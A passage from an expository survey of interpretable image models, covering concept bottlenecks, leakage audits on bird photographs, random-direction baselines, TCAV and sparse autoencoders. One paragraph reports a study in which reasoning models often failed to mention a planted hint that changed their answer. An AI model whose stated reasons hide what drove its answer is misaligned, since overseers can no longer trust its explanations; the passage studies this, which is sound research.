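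Researchers call this correction an intervention. It is the main practical advantage over a prototype, since nobody can correct a squared distance between two lists of activations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that interventions can also serve as hints. A radiologist who knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter that fact before the network processes the X-ray. Researchers therefore usually judge these models on the accuracy of the final answer, the accuracy of the concepts, and how much the final answers improve as someone enters more true concept values.

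As in ProtoPNet, only the last step resembles a scoring system, and it is informative only if the scores mean what their names suggest.

### How a concept score can mislead

Suppose there are four equally common species, and only the first two have long bills. Identifying a species takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits of information, and the true answer to "is the bill long?" provides one of them. Suppose also that the network scores "long bill" at 0.95 for every photograph of the first species, 0.85 for the second, 0.15 for the third and 0.05 for the fourth. All four scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. But each species has its own score, so the score contains two bits instead of one.

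The additional bit is leakage. Formally, the score Ĉᵢ of a concept leaks information about the answer Y if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where Cᵢ is the true concept and I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about other concepts. In the example, rounding the scores to 0 and 1 removes the leak.

Information can also reach the answer without passing through the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to make bottlenecks more accurate. For each concept, such a model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the score. With a score of 0.2, the mixture is 20% of the first list and 80% of the second. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per list, the label predictor receives 1,792 mixed numbers,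 while the user sees 112 scores. Both lists depend on the image, so they can carry details of the bird that the concepts don't cover. Other designs explicitly add unnamed activations alongside the concept scores.

The formula misses another kind of failure. Suppose the score for "long bill" is always exactly 1 or 0 and always correct, but the network computes it from the pattern on the tail. The score contains no more information than the true concept, so nothing leaks by this definition. A birdwatcher would still reject the tail pattern as evidence of a long bill. Her corrections to the score also may not work as she expects, because the label predictor learned from the network's own scores, which tracked the tail.

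A concept bottleneck can mislead if the label predictor bypasses the concept scores, or if those scores are based on evidence that a person would not accept.

### What the bird labels can support

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for both failures in CUB, the standard set of bird photographs, starting with the labels. In the original data, one crowd worker recorded the attributes of each photograph. Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes to 112 and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, including one for leg colour even when a branch hides the bird's legs.

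The two sets of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the labels the workers were sure of, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept that the species label lacks. This can happen when, for example, only the males of a species have a certain colour and most of the photographs show females.

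A network whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels. The models in the audit scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy this high requires predicting attributes typical of the species but not visible in the picture. Some of the gap may instead come from workers' mistakes, which a good network would not repeat. But a model that recognises the species can also predict all 112 concepts correctly from the species alone, without detecting any of them in the picture.

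Saralajew and colleagues then tested how accurately classifiers could identify species from the concepts alone. They gave three types of classifier the true per-image labels instead of the photographs, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. Standard models trained on the species-level labels exceed 70%, but the fairer comparison is with models trained on the same per-image labels, which reached 58% and 68%. Even this gap doesn't prove that the models used information they shouldn't have. A yes-or-no label for "red crown" discards the difference between a faint tinge and a bright patch, which a network can legitimately use. The researchers treat 37% as a reference point, not an upper limit.

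To check whether each model bypassed the concepts, they froze it and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the concept scores alone. If the probe does worse than the model, the model probably uses information other than those scores.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on its concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% |
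| Concept embedding model | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% |

The gap was largest for the concept embedding model with per-image labels, at about 15 percentage points. A probe on its internal lists reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in those lists, where the user could not see it. The smaller gaps for the ordinary bottleneck are harder to interpret because its label predictor was trained together with the backbone, while the probe was trained later. Saralajew and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference.

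### Concept scores from small patches

Even without a bypass, a model's concept scores can reveal too much. Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models in which only a linear probe on the concept scores predicted the species, and trained them on species-level concept labels without species labels. They then limited the receptive field with BagNet, which scores small patches separately.

| Backbone | Each score depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
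|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the species information in the ResNet-50's concept scores evidently depended on more than a local patch. A patch should be enough for a concept such as bill colour, but it isn't enough for the shape of the whole bird, which is probably one reason why concept accuracy falls too. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the backbone may change more than the receptive field.

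They note that 43% is close to the 37% that the true concepts support, but the comparison is loose because the 43% comes from training on species-level labels and the 37% from per-image labels. When they trained the same model on per-image labels, the probe reached only 25%, presumably because the restricted network had lost some legitimate evidence as well as the illegitimate evidence.

Joint training had the opposite effect. When Saralajew and colleagues also trained the BagNet-33 model to name the species, the probe's accuracy at naming species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

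The size of the activations may also carry species information. In a standard bottleneck, a concept's score is the product of the size of the activations, the size of the concept's weights, and the cosine of the angle between them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sizes accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and that large activations tended to push many concepts to their maximum at once. When they fixed both sizes, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Scores can still carry species information without size, since the ResNet-50 in the table used only the angle and its scores gave 72% species accuracy.

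### The head as a stand-in for the tail

With BagNet-33, each concept score comes from a single patch, so the patch can be located in the image. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the bird part that the concept names, in an image 224 pixels wide.

| Part that the concept names | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
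| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This makes sense because every photograph of a species has the same labels and the head identifies the species well, so the head predicts the colour of the tail even when the tail is out of the picture. Per-image labels reduced the problem but didn't solve it. A small receptive field limits how far apart the pieces of evidence can be, but the network can still rely on the wrong part of the image.

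Their last test works on any model. They blurred the part that a concept names and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

| Model | Range of scores | Fall after blurring the named part | Excess over a random area | Excess over an unrelated part | Species answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
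| Concept embedding model | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

The 0.437 and the 0.034 are not comparable because the models have different score ranges, backbones and ways of cropping the photographs, but each row can be read by itself. For BagNet-33, blurring the named part lowered the score about five times as much as blurring a random area. For the concept embedding model, the ratio was about two, and blurring an unrelated part had nearly the same effect as blurring the right one. This may be partly because a probability already close to 1 moves little. Still, the model changed its species answer in about a fifth of the cases while the displayed scores barely changed, so a user could not have told why the answer changed.

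The blurring also confirmed the role of the head in BagNet-33. Concepts about the head lost 0.755 when the head was blurred, while concepts about other parts lost only 0.135 when their own part was blurred.

### Concepts from other datasets and from language

Few image datasets label 112 attributes for each photograph, so a post hoc concept bottleneck model links concepts to the activations of an already trained backbone, which it leaves unchanged. For the concept "striped", one can collect photographs with and without stripes from a separate labelled dataset and fit a linear classifier that separates their activations. The classifier's weights form a direction, and an image's score for "striped" measures how far its activations extend along that direction.

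Alternatively, a vision-language model can supply the labels. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions, measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "a curved beak". An object detector that accepts text can draw a box around the beak, and a model that answers questions about images can indicate whether the beak is visible. A language model often also writes the list of concepts, so nobody has to list or label them by hand.

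These models can be very accurate. *Concepts from Representations*, by Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), starts from directions that an algorithm finds in CLIP's activations without labels, and has a language model name them and discard the unsuitable ones. It then represents each image as a weighted sum of a few named concepts, discarding the remainder. On the birds, it reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same backbone. Three earlier bottlenecks in the same comparison scored between 79.3% and 83.1%. However, the names may have little to do with this accuracy.

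### Random directions that classify well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions and trained only the last step. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions and approached the accuracy of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random directions.

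A tiny example shows how this is possible. Suppose a backbone produces just two activations, 3 and 1, and its original last layer scores "crow" as 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Someone draws the random directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) and labels them "striped" and "hooked bill". The scores are

striped = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

hooked bill = 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8

A new last layer can score "crow" as 0.4 × striped + 2.2 × hooked bill, which is 1.04 + 3.96 = 5. It also gives the same score as the original layer for any other pair of activations. Anyone who read the weights would conclude that a hooked bill is strong evidence for a crow, although the name "hooked bill" was arbitrary.

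The general argument has the same form. Let a be the list of activations and P the random directions, so that the concept scores are c = Pa. Suppose the activations of all images lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, which means that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a list z of only m numbers. If there are at least m random directions, then with probability 1

a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here undoes the multiplication by PU. A last layer with weights W on the original activations therefore has an exact equivalent on the random scores, with weights WU(PU)⁺. It can ignore the concepts as concepts, recover the activations and classify those.

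This proof assumes a flat subspace and a linear last layer, but real activations lie at best near a curved surface. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that enough scores can still preserve the information in that case, though recovering it may take a nonlinear last step. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to the dimension of the surface and only slowly with the number of activations, so a few hundred concepts might be enough for a network with thousands of activations. A card with five lines can preserve much less information this way, which is a reason to value sparsity in concept models as well.

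Named concepts may still be meaningful, but we can't determine that from accuracy. This applies to Gong and colleagues' result too, since their method chooses concepts that reconstruct the image's activations as closely as possible. The method allows only a few concepts per image, so its result would be harder to match with random directions, but its accuracy would not reveal a wrong name.

### When borrowed labels go wrong

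Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts themselves on artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They let each model learn its own last step, then replaced that step with the correct rule for turning true concepts into answers. If each score measures the concept it is named after, this rule should give the right answers. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

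| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned last step | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned last step hid every failure. The detector's 85% is also less impressive than it looks, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model can score well by rarely predicting one.

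Random labelling mistakes did little harm, because they tend to average out during training. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels leave the best-fitting linear rule unchanged if the errors are uncorrelated with the backbone's activations. But if a vision-language model makes a systematic mistake, such as reporting a boat whenever it detects water, the direction for "boat" will partly point towards water, and more photographs of the same kind will not correct it.

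The detector learned from natural photographs and these were geometric shapes on a white background, so it might do much better on birds. But any concept detector may fail on pictures unlike those it learned from. For example, a rule for "striped" fitted to fabrics may not work on feathers. To estimate this risk without concept labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the original collection of pictures from the new one. The more easily it succeeds, the less one should trust the borrowed concepts. In their tests on the artificial pictures, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy.

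### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that researchers have been too quick to treat all leakage as a defect. Outside benchmarks, he argues, nearly every list of concepts is incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which attributes will matter. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a strict bottleneck will struggle to recognise reptiles however well it learns the other concepts. The designer must then either accept a large loss of accuracy or let the missing information through by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that users will not accept the loss, so he concludes that some leakage is necessary.

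He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model's internal representation must contain a remainder R that supplies what the concepts C lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

In words, once the true concepts are known, the remainder is as informative about the answer Y as the whole image X. The information about each named concept must also be in the component that an intervention changes, so that a correction replaces the concept and leaves the remainder unchanged.

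Because the second condition is hard to enforce directly, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the species loss when all the concepts are set to their true values. This trains the label predictor on corrected concepts. He suspects that the second condition then largely follows, because using the corrected values is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere. In support, he trained a network with no concept loss but overwrote 22 of its activations with true concept values in the same way. The activations came to track the concepts moderately well. A photograph with a given concept had the higher activation in about 81% of comparisons with one that lacked it.

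His main test kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A strict bottleneck, trained independently, was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations reached 73.3%, and its accuracy rose further as he entered true concept values. Its concept scores were about as good as the strict model's. Without the extra loss term, corrections had little effect on a hybrid of this size.

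He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and strict models, and found that on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict models with different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the additional term shared only 2.0 with the strict model. He asks why the hybrid shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict model does.

One answer is that the five largest weights may account for little of the total. Suppose five concepts each contribute 2 points to a species' score and 500 unnamed activations each contribute 0.1. The concepts add up to 10 points and the rest to 50, yet a list of the top five would show only concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain its answers. This seems mistaken if an explanation is, in Rudin's sense, an account of how the model works. The strict model's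 label predictor uses only the 22 scores, so they determine its answer completely, even though they leave out much of what distinguishes the birds.

His evidence on corrections is also limited because the true values came from species-level labels. He describes the full set of 112 attributes as complete because each species has its own profile, so entering them one by one gradually reveals the species. A birdwatcher would enter what she sees, which matches those labels only about 82% of the time if the crowd workers are a guide. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores respond to the right evidence, but not whether corrections work. So neither study shows what happens when a person looks at a photograph and corrects a leaky model.

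They also disagree about whether the bird concepts are complete, mostly because they use different labels. The species-level profiles identify every species, but the attributes that workers recorded in individual photographs do not.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues cite Espinosa Zarlenga with approval and accept that leakage can be benign when the list of concepts is incomplete. Both sides hold that the additional information should have a known place in the model, separate from the concepts, but they differ over what counts as evidence that it does. Espinosa Zarlenga relies on accuracy, corrections and weights, while the audit also tests whether the score for "yellow wing" depends on the wing. That test seems more important for a user who wants to dispute an answer, because a model that infers the wing from the head could still do well on all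 of his measures.

### Reasons in sentences

Vision-language models can also justify an answer in sentences, such as "This is a hairy woodpecker because its bill is nearly as long as its head." This names the same concept as the bottleneck and is easier to read than a column of scores. But a sentence that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, whereas in a strict bottleneck the score for the bill is a term in the sum, so changing it changes the total by a known amount.

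A sentence that the model writes before its answer might influence that answer, since the model generates each word from the preceding ones. But the model can still use the whole photograph, so it resembles a hybrid model that combines named attributes with a very large unnamed part. For example, it could describe the bill but recognise the bird by its tail.

One way to test such reasons is to plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasons mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) did this by asking models written multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. The rates could be quite different for photographs or for newer models. To run the same test on photographs,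 one could print the wrong species name in a corner of the picture and check whether a model that gives that name still writes about the bill.

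## Features found inside the network

To build a concept bottleneck, researchers choose a list of named concepts and train the network to represent them. They can also search an already trained network for internal features that correspond to something people recognise. For example, a network trained to tell bedrooms from kitchens may have a unit that becomes more active whenever a picture contains a lamp, even though no one trained it to detect lamps. An explanation would then consist of the network's own units, labelled with the concepts they respond to.

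An advantage of finding features inside the network is that nobody would have to guess in advance which concepts matter. Rudin and colleagues point out that people label only what is useful for some task, so datasets ignore much of what a picture contains. In materials science, the important patterns may not have names yet. They also mention a skin-lesion dataset whose clinical attributes may have lacked the concept that a classifier relied on most.

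### Single neurons

David Bau and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with Network Dissection, which compares each neuron with labelled regions of photographs. A "neuron" here is one set of weights in a convolutional network, together with the grid of activations it produces. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and marks the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. It then compares the marked area with the area that annotators outlined for a concept, such as "lamp", over the whole collection:

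match = area in both / area in either

Suppose the areas a neuron marks add up to 1,000 small squares, the lamps cover 800, and 300 squares are in both. Together they cover 1,500 squares, so the match is 300/1,500 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector if its best match exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient. With an overlap of only 70 squares, the match would be 70/1,730, just above 0.04, and the neuron could count as a lamp detector although 93% of the area it marked was something else.

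Rudin and colleagues describe a neuron in a standard network for which the most strongly activating pictures include both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. Perhaps the neuron responds to a shape that table legs and columns share, in which case neither "table" nor "building" is the right name for it. Or it may respond to two unrelated things, in which case researchers would call it polysemantic, though Rudin and colleagues use the term "impure".

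### Directions for a chosen concept

If a network spreads a concept over many neurons, the natural unit is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of them. Lee and colleagues describe this as the standard approach since 2018, when Been Kim and colleagues published TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors. They obtain the direction v for a concept such as "striped" from a linear classifier, as post hoc concept bottlenecks do. For each zebra photograph, they then compute how the zebra score S would change if the activations a moved slightly in that direction:

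sensitivity = (∂S/∂a) · v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in the "striped" direction raises the "zebra" output for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. Kim and colleagues compare it with the scores of directions fitted to random collections of pictures, since almost any direction will have some effect. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives a perfect score.

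The direction can be impure too. According to Rudin and colleagues, a vector aimed at one concept may also have high activations for others. They therefore set a stricter goal, which is that all information about a concept should pass through one unit on its way to the answer. One way to write this, in the notation used for leakage, is

I(C; A_rest | A_c) = 0

Here C is the presence of the concept, A_c is the activation of its unit, and A_rest is everything else in the layer. Once the lamp unit's activation is known, the other units should add no information about lamps. A bottleneck can fail this condition even if it predicts every concept correctly. Requiring the other units to carry no information about lamps at all would be too strict, because beds and lamps occur together, so a bed unit is weak evidence of a lamp.

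Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, aims at this goal. It first makes a layer's activations uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. It then rotates them so that pictures of each chosen concept activate that concept's own axis as strongly as possible. Rudin and colleagues write that this makes the units purer without hurting accuracy. But uncorrelated activations can still carry information about each other, so whitening approximates the goal without guaranteeing it.

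Concept whitening works on one layer at a time and leaves a group of units without assigned concepts to hold everything else. Training needs example pictures for every concept, so assigning a concept to each unit in a 500-unit layer would require 500 collections of pictures. The computation from the whitened layer to the network's answer generally remains a black box.

### Why pictures alone do not settle the factors

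Unsupervised disentanglement, which means discovering the right axes without labels, would avoid these drawbacks. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that it is impossible without further assumptions.

Suppose two independent factors, size z₁ and darkness z₂, determine how a lesion looks, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

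The new factors also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly normal variables this makes them independent. A program that draws lesions from size and darkness can draw the same pictures from u₁ and u₂ by first converting them back. But u₁ mixes "large" with "dark", and a lesion with z = (1, 1) becomes u = (1.41, 0). Nothing in the pictures shows which pair is real. For factors with other distributions, one can convert each to a normal variable through its percentiles, rotate, and convert back. The theorem therefore covers any set of two or more independent factors, and each set has infinitely many mixed alternatives.

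The theorem does not rule out methods that make further assumptions about the data. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *DB-KSVD* that the problem may become solvable if each picture contains only a few of the possible features. Suppose most pictures contain only one of two features, so that their values are pairs like (3, 0) and (0, 2). The rotation turns these into (2.12, 2.12) and (1.41, −1.41). A method that selects the version with more zeros would reject the rotated one.

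The architecture can also help align individual neurons with concepts. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activations at random, the layer separated the classes as well as before, but far fewer neurons matched a concept. So the neurons of a trained network are not an arbitrary choice of axes, even if many of them respond to more than one concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

On one hypothesis, a network with 2,048 neurons can store many more than 2,048 features by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works if only a few features are present at once, and it would explain neurons that respond to both tables and temples. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes a list of activations e and computes

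z = σ(W_enc(e − b) + c)

ê = W_dec z + b

where z contains one score per direction, each column of W_dec is a direction, b and c are constants, and ê is the rebuilt list of activations. The function σ sets negative scores to zero. Training minimises

‖e − ê‖² + λ Σ zₖ

so λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer and smaller scores. The TopK version drops the second term and keeps only the K largest scores.

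Suppose there are two neurons and three directions of length 1: "table" (0.8, 0.6), "building" (0.8, −0.6) and "dog" (−1, 0). The constants are zero, the encoder uses the same numbers as the decoder, and K is 1.

| Photograph | Neurons 1 and 2 | Table score | Building score | Dog score | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | (2.4, 1.8) | 3 | 0.84 | −2.4 | (2.4, 1.8) |
| Building | (2.4, −1.8) | 0.84 | 3 | −2.4 | (2.4, −1.8) |
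| Dog | (−2, 0) | −1.6 | −1.6 | 2 | (−2, 0) |
| Table beside a building | (4.8, 0) | 3.84 | 3.84 | −4.8 | (3.07, 2.30) if it keeps "table" |

Neuron 1 is impure because it has the same activation for the table and the building, but the largest score distinguishes them. With K = 2, the autoencoder would rebuild the fourth photograph as (6.14, 0), which is too large because the two directions overlap and each score already includes part of the other's contribution. Matching pursuit, an older method that some newer autoencoders use, reduces this error by picking the strongest direction, subtracting its contribution and scoring what is left.

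Valentin and colleagues cite a condition under which such methods certainly find the right directions, provided the set of directions is already known. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, the number k of directions present at once must satisfy

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, the dog direction overlaps each of the others by 0.8, ignoring the sign. The limit is 1.125 features, so the guarantee covers only one feature at a time. Learning the directions as well is harder, and the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of directions.

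### Rebuilding activations and naming directions

An autoencoder can rebuild activations almost perfectly while its directions remain hard to name. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three collections of photographs, including CUB. To test names automatically, they cut each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model received the captions and activations for five pictures that strongly activated a direction, and proposed what the direction responds to. It then used that proposal to predict the activations in ten new pictures, five strongly activating and five random. The naming score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

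| Autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variance rebuilt | Mean naming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | About 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero. The matching-pursuit version had the best names while using far fewer directions at once, which is some evidence for sparsity, but its average score was still below 0.5. The average doesn't show what share of directions can be named, because a few excellent names among many useless ones can give the same average as many mediocre names.

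A low score may also result from the captioner. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out visual detail and that most of the resulting names were rather generic. In a small survey, people's scores agreed moderately with the language model's. Another measure, based on how similar the pictures that activate a direction are to each other, did not correlate with the naming score.

The directions also overlapped more than the hypothesis about stored features requires. The largest overlap was between 0.84 and 0.99 for matching pursuit, so the guarantee cited by Valentin and colleagues would again cover only one direction at a time. The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the autoencoders may still have found something real, but accurate reconstruction isn't evidence that they found the only possible answer.

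### Training the autoencoder again

If the directions are features of the network, a second autoencoder trained from a different random starting point should find them too. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a test of this on DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The test matches the directions from two runs as closely as possible, then averages the cosines of the angles between matched pairs. For TopK autoencoders the average was about 0.5, which the paper takes to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recurred and half were new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction were 60 degrees from its match, so this figure alone doesn't show how many concepts recurred.

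The paper's remedy, which ties the directions to the training data, appeared to make them much more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that both runs started from identical directions, so their agreement at the end was not evidence of stability. With random starting points, the new autoencoders converged towards each other at about half the rate of ordinary TopK ones. This undermines the remedy but also shows that ordinary training moves different runs closer together.

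Features that differ between runs may matter less than they seem to. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually, but together they covered subspaces that did reappear. This fits the rotation argument, since two runs can learn the same plane but different axes within it. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms, which suggests that the study used text, so the result may not carry over to images.

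Autoencoders may find different directions on each run partly because of their encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best few directions for each example, and reports much better agreement between runs on both vision and language models. But Valentin and colleagues used a very different algorithm on DINOv2 and got similar results to autoencoders, which they take as a sign that autoencoders find good solutions. A method can reconstruct activations about as well as any other and still choose different directions each time, so it is worth checking that a direction reappears in other runs before naming it.

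### Building the directions into the prediction

An autoencoder trained on a finished network is a post hoc method, and the network never uses the rebuilt activations. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make it use them. They insert a TopK autoencoder between two layers of a B-cos network, the kind whose output equals a weighted sum of its inputs for any given image. The later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds, so nothing can bypass the directions. The encoder has no added constants, which keeps the whole chain a weighted sum. The score for class c is then exactly

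score_c = Σₖ contributionₖ,c

where each contribution adds up, over all positions in the picture, the direction's activation times a weight that depends on the picture. In the same way, each direction's activation is an exact sum over pixels, which gives it a map without stretching a coarse grid.

They use this to examine a basketball picture that the network labelled "volleyball". The explanation might look like this, with invented numbers:

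| Direction | Volleyball | Basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Jerseys | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Limbs | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Found only for volleyball | 1.2 | 0 |
| Found only for basketball | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the evidence supports both sports. Volleyball leads by 0.5 points, 0.3 from the last two directions and 0.2 from the shared ones. A saliency map would have marked the players and the ball for both classes. The table is possible because all classes share one set of 8,192 or 16,384 directions, whereas several earlier methods found separate concepts for each class.

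Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted directions in order of their contributions, the class score fell faster than when they used the importance measures of earlier methods. In an early layer, deleting only a few directions ruined accuracy. These directions contributed to every decision, so they are more like the intercept on a scorecard than like a concept.

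One score measures whether a direction responds to similar things in different pictures. It compares DINOv2's activations in the regions that the direction's maps mark, then subtracts the result for random maps. The directions scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for ordinary B-cos neurons. This is a clear improvement, but the score depends on another network. If DINOv2 and the classifier both respond to something people can't see, such as traces of compression, the score will be high for a direction that no person could name.

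### What completeness guarantees

Most autoencoders remain outside the prediction, which raises the question of how much an explanation in terms of their directions leaves out. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, answer it with a chain of bounds. Split the network into a first part, which produces the activations, and a second part, which turns them into class scores. Then

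completeness error ≤ output error ≤ L × rebuilding error

The rebuilding error is the typical distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The output error is the typical change in the class scores when the second part receives the rebuilt activations. The completeness error is the error that remains after replacing the second part with the best possible function of the directions' scores. L is the largest factor by which the second part can magnify a change. If the second part is a single weighted sum with weights (3, 4), then L is the length of that weight vector, 5, and a rebuilding error of 0.1 can cause an output error of at most 0.5.

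If both the decoder and the second part of the network are linear, the directions' contributions add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt activations, so any gap between the explanation and the original score comes from rebuilding alone. On a ResNet-50, the output error was about a quarter of the bound at the final layer and a tenth at earlier layers. For nonlinear decoders, the bound on the contributions was at least hundreds of times too large, so it offers little assurance. These errors are averages over many pictures, and the explanation of a single picture may be less accurate.

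The guarantee concerns how much the concepts capture and doesn't ensure that they are meaningful. Enough random directions, like those in the bottlenecks with arbitrary names, would also be complete by this definition. Kůr and colleagues agree that the meaning of the concepts needs to be evaluated separately.

### Several names for the same pictures

The usual way to name a direction is to look at the pictures that activate it most. Suppose the top ten all show yellow school buses. "School bus", "yellow" and "large vehicle" fit equally well, and they make different predictions for other pictures:

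| New picture | If it means "school bus" | If it means "yellow" | If it means "large vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another yellow school bus | Active | Active | Active |
| A sparrow on a branch | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A yellow taxi | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A grey coach | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Only the taxi and the coach can distinguish between the names. Chiaburu and colleagues tested names automatically on strongly activating pictures and random ones. These resemble the first two rows, so a wrong name could score well. Automatic labels can also be completely wrong. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues matched their directions with common English words, the direction they describe as "limbs" was labelled "flexible", the best of three suggestions.

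Better tests change one attribute and leave the rest of the picture alone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, had an image generator edit bird photographs, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and removed failed edits by hand. They had already matched each attribute with up to three directions whose activity best agreed with the annotators' labels. They then computed

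alignment = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the net share of pairs in which the directions for the new attribute switch on, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that disappears. If the "spotted" directions switch on in 40 of 100 pairs and off in 5, Δ_add is 0.35. If the "solid" ones switch off in 30 and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.20, and the alignment is 0.55.

For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations for birds, larger sets of directions matched the labels better, up to 2,048 directions. But their alignment peaked early and then fell sharply, because a larger set is more likely to contain a direction that happens to accompany spotted breasts without responding to the spots. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized sets. Their test also gave nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder, while the measure of how much a direction's pictures resemble each other hardly changed. The test's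 main weakness is that the generator might alter more than the breast.

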